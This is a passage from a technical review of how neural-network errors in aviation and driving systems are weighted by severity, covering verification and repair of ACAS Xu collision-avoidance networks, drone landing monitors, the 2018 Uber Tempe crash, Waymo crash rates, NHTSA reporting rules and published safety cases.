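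After longer training, a single large network gave a different advisory than the table did in 2.02% of the table's 120 million states, or about 2.4 million. The percentage doesn't show which states these are. The network might advise a weak turn instead of a strong one in some of them, and "clear of conflict" with an aircraft straight ahead in others.

In simulated encounters, this network had fewer near mid-air collisions than the lookup table. The first set of 45 small networks had 25% more near mid-air collisions than an updated lookup table, although the two sets of advisories looked similar when plotted. The table below compares the small networks in 10 million encounters. A reversal is a change from turning one way to turning the other.

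| Version | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Updated lookup table | 1.47 | 2.7% |
| First small networks | 1.85 | 4.8% |
| After removing a jump in the scores | 1.56 | 4.4% |
| After also training with run-time adjustments | 1.45 | 3.1% |

Part of the trouble came from the asymmetric penalty, which had widened the gap between the scores of the best and second-best advisories. ACAS Xu adjusts the scores during flight, for instance to stop a strong turn from ending too early, and with the wider gap these adjustments no longer changed the advisory as often as they should. Training on the adjusted policy largely fixed this. If every encounter counts equally, the final networks had about 1,451 near collisions and the table 1,472, a difference well within chance.

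### Proving one property

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that even 1.5 million simulated encounters can't prove the absence of faults, because the networks accept any value between the tested ones. They wrote ten properties that the networks should satisfy and tried to prove each over a whole region of inputs. One property is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, within set ranges of distance and speed.

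The proof relies on the simple arithmetic of the networks' hidden nodes, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Once every node is fixed as active (passing its number on) or inactive (giving zero), the network is a linear function, and a standard solver can check whether any input in the region violates the property. With 300 nodes there could be 2³⁰⁰ patterns of activity, too many to check individually. Reluplex fixes a node only when necessary, and in these tests it never had to fix anything close to all 300 at once. If it finds no violation, none exists, unless rounding errors in the solver affected the result, which is a small risk.

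Two properties about an intruder directly ahead held in all 42 networks tested. The failures were less serious. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed in 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advisory. Property 8 requires the network to advise either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" after a weak left turn, when vertical separation is large. One network violated it, and simulations had already shown the same discrepancy. Because the aircraft are so far apart vertically, the likely result is a needless turn rather than a collision.

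A proved property covers only one answer at a time. It doesn't show that an aircraft following the advisories will avoid a collision, which Katz and colleagues left to future work. It may not even determine the advisory that the pilot or autopilot receives, because sensors are imprecise and ACAS Xu therefore evaluates several possible states and averages their scores. Suppose that higher scores are better and two states are equally likely. In one, left scores 10, "clear of conflict" 9 and right 0. In the other, right scores 10, "clear of conflict" 9 and left 0. "Clear of conflict" isn't the best answer in either state, but it has the highest average, at 9 compared with 5 for both left and right.

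### Repair under a hard constraint

Provable repair turns such a property into a requirement on the repaired network $N'$:

$$N'(x)\in Y\quad\text{for every } x\in X$$

*X* is a region of inputs and *Y* is the set of permitted outputs. In a risk score, enough improvements elsewhere can offset a violation, but this condition allows no violations. It is like an error limit of zero for one tier, except that the tier contains infinitely many inputs.

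Each weight in a neural network helps decide which nodes are active and then helps compute the output. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) made the problem solvable by giving these two jobs to separate copies of the network. They change only the copy that computes the output, so the changes don't affect which nodes are active. If the changes stay within one layer, the output varies linearly with them.

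In their small example, a network outputs −0.5 for the input 0.5, but should output between −1 and −0.8. For the input 1.5 it outputs −1, but should output between −0.2 and 0. With changes *a*, *b* and *c* to three numbers in the first layer, the outputs become

$$-0.5-0.5a\qquad\text{and}\qquad -1-1.5a+1.5b+c$$

For the first requirement, *a* must be at least 0.6. If *a* is 0.6, then 1.5*b* + *c* must be at least 1.7 for the second. The smallest total change is therefore *a* = 0.6, *b* ≈ 1.13 and *c* = 0. A solver does the same for thousands of requirements and either finds the smallest repair or proves that no repair exists in that layer. To cover a region, the solver only has to constrain the corners of the pieces on which the network is linear.

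Finding those pieces was practical only in two dimensions, but property 8 covers a five-dimensional region. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore repaired ten two-dimensional slices through the region, each containing violations. The repair took 21 seconds and guaranteed the property everywhere on those slices. The guarantee did not extend to other slices, where the repair corrected 5,176 of 5,466 known violations and broke none of 5,466 correct answers. Fine-tuning corrected 5,250 of the violations but broke 650 of the correct answers.

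Hard constraints can also make a model less accurate on other inputs. When the same method forced an image classifier to label 752 unusual photographs correctly, its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the same 752 photographs lowered it by 13 to 15 points.

### From slices to whole regions

Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, covered the full five-dimensional regions by combining retraining with proof. Their tool searches for the inputs that violate a property most badly and retrains the network with a penalty for each:

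$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta)+\sum_i \mu_i\max(0,\,-c_i(\theta))$$

*L* is the ordinary training loss for network weights θ, and $c_i$ is negative if the network still violates the property on counterexample *i*. Each penalty weight $\mu_i$ starts at 1 and doubles until the violation disappears. A separate verifier then checks the whole region. If it finds another counterexample, the process starts again. The penalties are an ordinary weighted sum, and the guarantee comes only from the verifier's final check.

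SpecRepair succeeded in 28 of 36 cases, and its repaired networks gave the same advisory as the originals on a median of 99.5% of sampled inputs. An earlier method, nRepair, succeeded in 29 but kept only 87.6% of the advisories. The training data are not public, so the researchers sampled inputs uniformly. That sample doesn't reflect how often aircraft meet in each position or how much harm a changed advisory would do.

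A more basic problem with the success rates is that 33 of the 36 cases concern property 2, whose violations Katz and colleagues had judged acceptable. The other three cases were property 7 (no strong turn when the vertical separation is large), property 8, and a combination of five properties, and none of the methods repaired any of them. Counting repaired cases has the same weakness as accuracy, because it gives a harmless violation the same weight as one that could cause a collision. So although the 28 successes are good evidence that the technique works on networks of this size, they are weak evidence that it makes flying safer.

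*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ProRepair, a method that repaired all 36 networks in the test, compared with 8 for the best earlier provable method. Most repairs took under five seconds. ProRepair divides a network into early layers, which extract features from the input, and later layers, which turn the features into an answer. The preimage is the set of all features that the later layers turn into a permitted answer. ProRepair finds a small box inside this set and adjusts only the early layers until the features of the input that caused the error fall within the box.

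For a whole region, ProRepair repairs the worst violation it can find and then tries to verify the result. If verification fails, it cuts the region in half along the input that seems to matter most and continues with each part. One network needed 445 parts. This test again used only property 2, and it compared successes and running times without measuring how many other advisories changed. It therefore shows that ProRepair greatly extends provable repair, but not whether the repairs make the policy worse elsewhere.

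### Repairing a mistake made several steps earlier

A controller can break a safety rule long after the decision that caused it. A car already going too fast to stop in time has no safe action left, so changing its last action won't help. *AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) therefore searches for an earlier correction to an unsafe simulated run, such as braking sooner, and retrains the controller on the corrected run. This improves the controller on examples but doesn't prove that it is safe in all other cases.

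Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, combined the search for earlier corrections with a proof. Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide all possible states into cells and take one action in each. It computes, step by step, every state the vehicle could reach, with a margin for what it can't compute exactly. If any of them are unsafe, it looks for another action at that step, and if no action helps, it goes back a step and tries again. If repairs conflict because they need different actions in the same cell, a solver looks for one controller that satisfies them all.

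Any repaired controller that ReachECO returns is safe from every permitted starting state for the period checked, as long as the vehicle model is correct. For adaptive cruise control, ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. When given in advance the states from which a crash is unavoidable, it changed the action in about 8% of the cells. Fine-tuning with the same information also led to a proof of safety, but changed the action in about 97% of the cells.

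The original controller for a simulated car moving in two dimensions did nothing unsafe in 1,000 sampled runs, but the attempt to prove it safe failed. The proof succeeded after ReachECO changed 39 cells. The original controller may have had a real but rare fault, since 1,000 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or the safety margin may have caused a false alarm. Kresse and colleagues tested no aircraft, and all their systems had few dimensions.

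### A guarantee or a lower risk score

Judging repairs by proof and judging them by weighted risk can lead to different choices of network. Suppose a collision-avoidance network causes 150 near collisions in a million simulated encounters, 5 of them because it outputs "clear of conflict" for an intruder directly ahead. A provable repair removes those 5 but changes advisories elsewhere and causes 12 new near collisions, bringing the total to 157. Retraining the original network instead cuts the total to 120 but leaves 2 of the original 5.

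If the simulation matches real traffic, retraining prevents more harm. But the total harm depends on how often each encounter appears in the simulation, while the proof holds regardless. A proof also avoids the sampling problem of small tiers, because it rules out errors in the whole region. It seems best to require the property first, then choose the network with the lowest risk score among those that satisfy it. None of the ACAS Xu repair studies reported how many near collisions occurred in simulated encounters after the repair, so they don't show how often satisfying the property conflicts with lowering risk.

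### When the input is a camera image

"An intruder directly ahead" is easy to write as ranges of distance, angle and speed, but "a person on the lawn below" has no such description in pixels. An image of 1,024 by 576 pixels contains about 1.8 million colour values, and a rule that picked out every image of a person would already perform the network's task. Provable repair of image networks therefore starts from given pictures. Ma and colleagues required a classifier to give the right answer for every image that could be made by very slightly changing the brightness of each pixel in a picture of one handwritten digit. They succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts. The same guarantee for a photograph of one person would not cover photographs of other people.

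For drones, researchers therefore rely more on simulated flights and labelled images. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) simulated over 5,000 flights with PX4, widely used open-source drone software, and its camera-based obstacle avoidance. They searched for obstacle layouts that cause trouble, so their failure rates don't apply to ordinary flights. They counted a flight as safe if the drone hit nothing and kept a safe distance from obstacles. Earlier work set that distance at 1.5 metres, but Khatiri and colleagues labelled a subset of flights by hand instead.

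One study tested whether a drone's decisions become uncertain before it enters an unsafe state. It counted decisions as uncertain if the waypoints the drone was told to follow became inconsistent within a short time, for example by switching repeatedly between two ways around an obstacle. In two sets of flights, 64% and 89% of the unsafe states followed such uncertainty, and the rest came without a clear warning. Only 50% to 74% of uncertain decisions led to an unsafe state.

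A monitor that had learned what normal waypoints look like recognised uncertain behaviour with a precision of at least 90%. On average, it first raised an alarm about 46 seconds before the drone came within a metre of an obstacle. It predicted danger less reliably, with a precision of 74% and a recall of 87% at best. That is useful for a warning but a poor basis for choosing test cases, because a suite built from uncertain flights would miss many of the dangerous ones. The label "unsafe" covers both crashes and passes that were merely too close, so these figures don't distinguish errors by how harmful they are.

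### Finding a place to land

Emergency landing gives a clearer example of scoring errors by their consequences. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) used a network that labels each pixel of a street scene photographed from about 50 metres up. The drone looks for a patch of ground without roads, cars or buildings, flies there and opens a parachute. The serious error is labelling a road as safe ground.

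People are not on the list of unsafe classes. An earlier hazard analysis by the same researchers had concluded that a drone must avoid busy roads at all costs, but may come down near pedestrians if something such as a parachute slows it enough. The test reflects this in a hazard score for each landing patch *c*, based on the true labels:

$$H(c)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c \text{ contains any unsafe pixel}\\[2pt] 0.5\times\dfrac{\sum_l m_l s_l}{3} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

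Here $m_l$ is the share of the patch in class *l*, and $s_l$ is 3 for trees, 2 for unidentified background, 1 for people and 0 for grass and other low plants. A patch with a single pixel of road scores 1, and a patch covered by trees scores 0.5. A patch with 10% people and 90% grass scores only 0.017. With the parachute, this error is near the bottom of the scale, whereas it was catastrophic, the top of the scale, for the drone without a parachute that landed on two people on a lawn.

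The safety gain is how much lower the hazard score is than if the drone had opened its parachute on the spot. On 70 test images, the network's first choice of patch gave an average gain of 0.50. Checking each patch again at full resolution, and rejecting it if anything unsafe appeared, raised the average gain to 0.65. But the check still accepted 18% of the unsafe patches, and 34% in artificial fog.

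A stricter check used the risk classes directly. If the network was unsure whether a pixel was a tree or a person, the check counted it as safe, because both were permitted. If it was unsure between a tree and a road, the check rejected the patch. The stricter check accepted 10% of the unsafe patches instead of 18%, but rejected 19% of the safe ones instead of 11%. The average gain fell slightly, from 0.65 to 0.63, probably because the drone more often ran out of patches and had to come down where it was. With only 70 images, a difference this small could be due to chance. Still, the result is a warning that catching more of the grave errors doesn't always make the whole system safer.

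### The missing tiers

Guerin and colleagues had to invent their hazard scores because UAVid, the set of aerial images they used, labels roads, people and trees but doesn't grade how serious it is to confuse them. They noted that other uses might need other values. The ten ACAS Xu properties aren't graded by severity either. Neither has agreed risk levels like those that the Japanese working group and car makers assigned to 12 misclassification types. It is unclear whether any other published benchmark for aerial perception does. Existing aviation schemes don't supply such levels, because SORA rates a whole flight and design assurance levels apply to a piece of software.

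Aerial tiers would have to specify the aircraft as well as the error. For emergency landing, each entry could list the true class, the predicted class, what lies below and whether the drone has a parachute. For runway detection, one tier boundary could be whether the cropped image keeps at least three runway corners, since Zouzou and colleagues found the position estimate unreliable with fewer. Two crops that overlap the true box equally well would then fall into different tiers if one lost only a strip of grass and the other lost two corners.

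## Deployed vehicles: crash records and accident investigations

Engineers assign risk tiers before a vehicle operates, while accident investigators start from a known harm and trace the errors behind it. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise.

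### How the Tempe car classified the pedestrian

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when it detected the woman it hit, 5.6 seconds before impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

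| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
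| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of its class. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. A vehicle or bicycle could get the goal of following its lane. The software therefore treated the woman as either standing still or moving along the road, but never as crossing it.

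These wrong predictions used up the time for ordinary braking. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash. Stopping in that distance would have taken steady braking of about 4 m/s², well within the 7 m/s² that Uber allowed the system. At 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software first recognised an emergency, about 22 metres were left, and stopping would have taken 8.4 m/s².

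A tiered test could have exposed the classification failure if its high tier had included people pushing bicycles across a road between junctions. It would also have needed to assign a tier to each wrong class. In the table of plus signs by Cheng and colleagues, mistaking a pedestrian for a vehicle is half as serious as mistaking one for background. In Uber's software, "other" was nearly as bad as background, because the planner ignored these objects unless they were directly in the car's path. A suite of single images would still have missed the loss of tracking history, which appears only in a sequence of images.

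Classification tests would not have covered the braking design, even if the system had scored perfectly on them. When the system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act. Uber added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If full braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the system slowed the car only gradually and sounded an alert. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

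The operator also failed to monitor the road, which the NTSB named as the probable cause. She looked down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Uber's system had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. According to the injury formula in *EPSM*, reducing the impact speed from 39 to 10 mph lowers a 49-year-old's chance of dying from about 31% to 0.5%.

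Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassification and to brake as hard as allowed even when braking can't prevent a crash. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019).

Counting Uber's earlier crashes, even by severity, would not have shown how its software treated a person crossing the road between junctions. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. In 33 of their 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, another vehicle had struck the test car.

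### Waymo's crash rates by outcome

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has driven enough miles for its crash rates to be meaningful. Its researchers' latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, published in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo applies the same methods to its newest figures, which cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same areas and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

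| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.011 (0.002–0.032) | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

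The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated with the standard exact formula for counts, assuming the human rate is known. The top of the interval for Waymo's rate is 1.3 times the bottom for crashes with any injury, 1.6 times for crashes with airbag deployment, and 14 times for crashes with serious injuries. The reduction in serious injuries is still clear, because even nine such crashes would be far below 58.

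Single cities have much less data. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, where it has driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none.

Waymo raises the human benchmark rate for crashes with any injury because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for the other two outcomes, so it probably underestimates those reductions.

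Counting every reported collision equally would obscure the important ones. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Since mid-2025, Waymo (2025) has focused its public page on three more serious outcomes, which it considers more relevant to safety.

### Independent checks and criticism

For *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, read the description of every crash that operators of highly automated vehicles had reported from July 2021 to December 2024. It excluded the 78% of crashes for which it judged that a reasonable person would not have called the police. It then compared Waymo's remaining crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles, with police-reported human crashes. A ratio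 below 1 means that Waymo had a lower crash rate than human drivers.

| Crash | Waymo crashes | Human rate per million miles | Waymo rate divided by human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Struck from behind by another vehicle | 13 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
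| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |

The overall result supports Waymo's own result, but one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes are too few to show whether Waymo was safer for pedestrians or cyclists. Waymo's newer and larger count is more informative, with 7 pedestrian injury crashes against 93 expected and 9 cyclist injury crashes against 65 expected.

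Death rates are even harder to compare. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash in those 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about one. By the rule for clean tests, a rate of up to 0.06 per million miles is still plausible, nearly three times the human rate of 0.022. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because its cars have driven too few miles to show a significant difference.

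Teoh and colleagues also point out that about half of the Waymo cars in the police-reportable crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) measured this effect across all US operators of driverless cars. Among crashes above a set level of severity, 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers caused an injury. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the first figure to 44%, so occupancy accounts for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag crashes fell by about as much as its injury crashes. This is a good answer for the overall crash rate, but the injury figures still depend partly on how many people were in the car.

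Being safer than the average driver is also a limited standard, because that average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Quartz (2026) reported that analysts also had reservations because Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate comparable rates for their cars.

### How the US reporting order sorts crashes

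Nearly all these figures start from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires from companies. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers crashes on public roads in which the automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. For systems that do the whole driving task, it sets two deadlines:

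| Deadline | Crashes covered |
|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death, someone taken to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle towed away |
| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with property damage likely to exceed $1,000, or with less damage if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or struck something |

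These tiers roughly rank severity, but they mix what happened with what could have happened. If a car nudges a cyclist and only scratches the bicycle, the crash is in the same tier as a fatal one. Teoh and colleagues judged that 33 of the 39 pedestrian crashes in their sample were too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police.

Towing is a poor sign of severity in crashes involving automated vehicles. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other party's vehicle was, and attributes the difference to fleets towing any car that can't resume driving itself. When a crash counted as severe if any vehicle was towed, reversing crashes appeared to make up 10.3 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human-driven ones. When it counted as severe only if the other party's vehicle was towed, there were no severe driverless reversing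 crashes.

The 2025 amendment also ended the reporting requirement for many minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the automated one. If a car brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there and the driver behind hits it, causing $800 of damage and no injury or tow, the company does not have to report it. The Japanese risk table lists almost the same error, with a more serious collision, as a hazard. NHTSA made the change because minor crashes rarely help its investigations. This is reasonable for finding defects, but it leaves less evidence about needless braking.

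In May 2026, NHTSA kept the order in this form while it works to make the order a regulation (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). The agency declined to require reports of near misses or total mileage, and described the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies.

The rates above don't include hazards that involve no crash, such as a self-driving car delaying an ambulance, which could lead to a death. *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the head of NHTSA told self-driving car companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles.

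### From network errors to crashes

Crash rates describe the whole vehicle, including its planner, brakes and remote staff, and the behaviour of everyone around it. They don't show how often a network mistakes a pedestrian for something else. For one network in one vehicle, the relationship could be written as

$$C=\sum_k n_k\,e_k\,h_k$$

where *C* is crashes per mile caused by the network's errors, $n_k$ is how often the car meets situation *k* per mile, $e_k$ is the chance of a high-tier error there, and $h_k$ is the chance that the error ends in a crash. Suppose a pedestrian enters the car's path every 100 miles, the network misses one in 1,000 of them, and one miss in 1,000 leads to a collision. That makes one collision per 100 million miles. A tiered test suite measures $e_k$ and driving logs supply $n_k$, but $h_k$ depends on the rest of the vehicle. In Tempe, the braking delay and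 the distracted operator made it much higher than it needed to be.

The severity of a crash also differs from the risk beforehand, because the outcome depends partly on luck. Teoh and colleagues mention a Waymo car that struck a 9-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. Classified by outcome, this is one of 183 injury crashes, but a risk tier assigned in advance would place a failure to avoid a child near the top, regardless of the injuries.

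A company could try to link high-tier errors to crashes by comparing crash rates before and after it installs a network that makes fewer of these errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in injury crashes, Waymo would need roughly 520 million miles with each network. Detecting the same fall in serious-injury crashes would take about 32 billion miles with each. Waymo currently pools data across software releases, partly because splitting it would leave too little for each release.

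Comparing individual encounters would need far fewer miles. Researchers could rerun the network on sensor recordings of crashes and near misses, and of similar encounters that ended safely, then check whether high-tier errors were more common in the crashes and near misses. The two groups would need to match in software version, speed and type of encounter. Companies have these recordings, but the federal crash reports contain neither the network's outputs nor the safe encounters.

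Simulation can estimate $h_k$ if it includes the network's errors. *TeraSim* (2025) estimated that the open-source driving system Autoware crashes about once every 240 miles, over 2,000 times the human rate it used for comparison. But the researchers gave the planner the true positions of all objects, so none of those crashes came from a perception error. Adding errors at the rates measured for each tier would show how many more crashes they cause. The detector tests described earlier linked detection scores to collisions, but only in simulation.

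Nobody seems to have published a link between a network's error rates by risk tier and the crash record of a fleet that uses it. The Tempe investigation comes closest, but it traces only one death, which isn't enough to calculate a rate. A planned NHTSA rule, listed by the Office of Management and Budget, would identify metrics that both track and predict safety outcomes. Error rates by tier could be among them if companies released enough data to test whether those rates predict crashes.

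## Safety cases and rules: separate error limits for each risk tier

Developers have to decide whether a network is good enough before it has any crash records. They usually justify this decision with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case starts with a claim about the whole vehicle and divides it into narrower claims, until a test result, an analysis or a review can support each one. A test suite supplies the evidence for claims about how often the network is wrong.

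### SMIRK, a published safety case

Companies rarely publish their safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one for the neural networks in SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and exists only in a driving simulator. The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that divides the argument into six stages (scope, requirements, data, training, testing and installation) and requires 34 documents as evidence.

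The stated use is limited to a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network compares that part of the image with the training data and rejects the detection if the two are too different. The car brakes only if the detection passes this check.

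The hazard analysis identified two hazards. Missing a pedestrian has very high severity, but the driver can still brake. Braking for something that isn't a pedestrian has high severity, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The team therefore set separate limits for the two errors and varied the limits by distance. Engineers who had not helped develop the network then tested it on 208,884 images that the developers had never used.

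| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections, and the filter corrected this. Borg and colleagues concluded that the complete system met every requirement. But for the last row, 2.3% of sequences failed, which is within the 3% limit used in the results but above the 1% limit in the written requirement.

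The team took the 93% limit from an example in the AMLAS guidance, after checking that SMIRK could work with it, and adapted others from earlier research, rather than basing the limits on an estimate of harm. Deriving a limit from a safety goal is difficult for this kind of network. Ferreira and colleagues contrast cars with factory robots, which can avoid people by comparing their braking distance with the distance to any obstacle. A car that stopped for every obstacle would be too cautious to use, so its safety depends on telling pedestrians from vehicles, which a simple distance rule can't check.

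### Two slices above the limit

Borg and colleagues also measured errors in nine slices of the test data, chosen for technical reasons or for fairness. One slice was the whole set, and the others included near and far pedestrians, walkers and runners, men, women and children, and people partly outside the camera's view. The table shows four of the nine slices, at all distances.

| Slice | Images with a pedestrian | Missed by detector alone | Missed with filter |
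|---|---|---|---|
| Partly outside the view | 1,031 | 165 (16.0%) | 226 (21.9%) |
| Men | 67,609 | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Women | 67,569 | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Children | 67,534 | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |

Nearly all the misses that make the children's result look bad were more than 80 metres away, where the requirements don't apply. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, and SMIRK met them, with 0.81% missed within 50 metres. They did not do this for the other slices.

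The filtered system missed 21.9% of people partly outside the view, about three times the 7% allowed for near pedestrians as a whole, so this group would have failed if judged separately. It makes up only 0.5% of the images and hardly affects the overall result. Borg and colleagues recorded the weakness in a log of known errors and described it as expected, because partly visible people are a familiar problem for detectors.

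The men's slice, which contains only one simulated figure, a construction worker, seems to have failed too. The published counts imply that nearly all 2,600 misses were within 50 metres. Each of the three figures in the test followed the same 616 routes, so the worker should account for about a third of the 87,000 near images with a pedestrian, or 29,000. That gives a miss rate of about 9%. The training images showed only people in casual and business clothes, so the filter may have rejected the worker because of his clothes.

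The filter therefore had the same kind of side effect as a repair. Within 80 metres it removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 misses, about nine times as many. Most of the new misses were of one person. Some of the removed detections were of real children whose boxes fitted badly, and braking for them would have been right. A limit for each slice would have exposed the problem before the team accepted the filter.

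The 208,884 images came from only 1,888 simulated scenes, which used three human figures and two geometric shapes, so they provide little evidence of how SMIRK would respond to a different person.

The team then tested the complete system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. The network made no error, so a perfect score in every tier would not have prevented this collision. The car stopped in all four encounters with the construction worker, but four are too few to reveal an error that affects one image in eleven.

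### The AIST guideline and its trial

Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) publishes a guideline on the quality of machine-learning systems. Developers who follow it list the situations their system will meet, then check that the data cover them and that the network works in them. AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline, 2nd revision Annex 2* (2021) describes a trial on BDD100K, a set of 100,000 American driving images.

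The trial described a sample of about 2,000 images by seven attributes, such as weather, road type and where any pedestrian was. These attributes allow 54,000 combinations, so most had no images. AIST therefore named the risky combinations in advance, such as a pedestrian on the road on a rainy night, and checked whether each had at least 100 images. It recommended recording scores for these combinations as well as for the whole set.

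This is close to a test suite tiered by scene. Testing on 100 images is enough to find a gross weakness but not to show that a network is safe, because the true error rate could be about 3% even if the network makes no errors. AIST also suggested filling rare combinations with video frames from one second before and after an existing image, which triples the number of images but adds no new encounters.

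Some of the trial's choices show how easily a test can leave out a danger. AIST listed combinations it considered impossible and recommended excluding them from the training data as probable labelling errors. One was a pedestrian on a highway, which appeared in about 0.1% of the sample. Such pedestrians are rare, but people do get out of broken-down cars, and a car that failed to detect them at highway speed would probably kill them.

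In the same trial, AIST also removed small objects, after discussions with Toyota about concentrating on those near the car. When it left out every object that fitted within 30 by 30 pixels, the YOLOv4 detector's mean average precision rose from 62.3% to 72.9%, and its score for people rose from 51.2% to 62.5%. Retraining the detector without these objects may have helped, but AIST also removed them from the validation images, so part of the gain must come from an easier test. It is impossible to tell how much from the published scores.

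AIST warned that giving priority to special cases may lower overall performance, and left developers to decide which matters more. Ishikawa and colleagues, who developed the Japanese safety benchmark, write that AIST's guideline, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 share the idea of analysing the risk of each type of error separately.

### What standards and laws require

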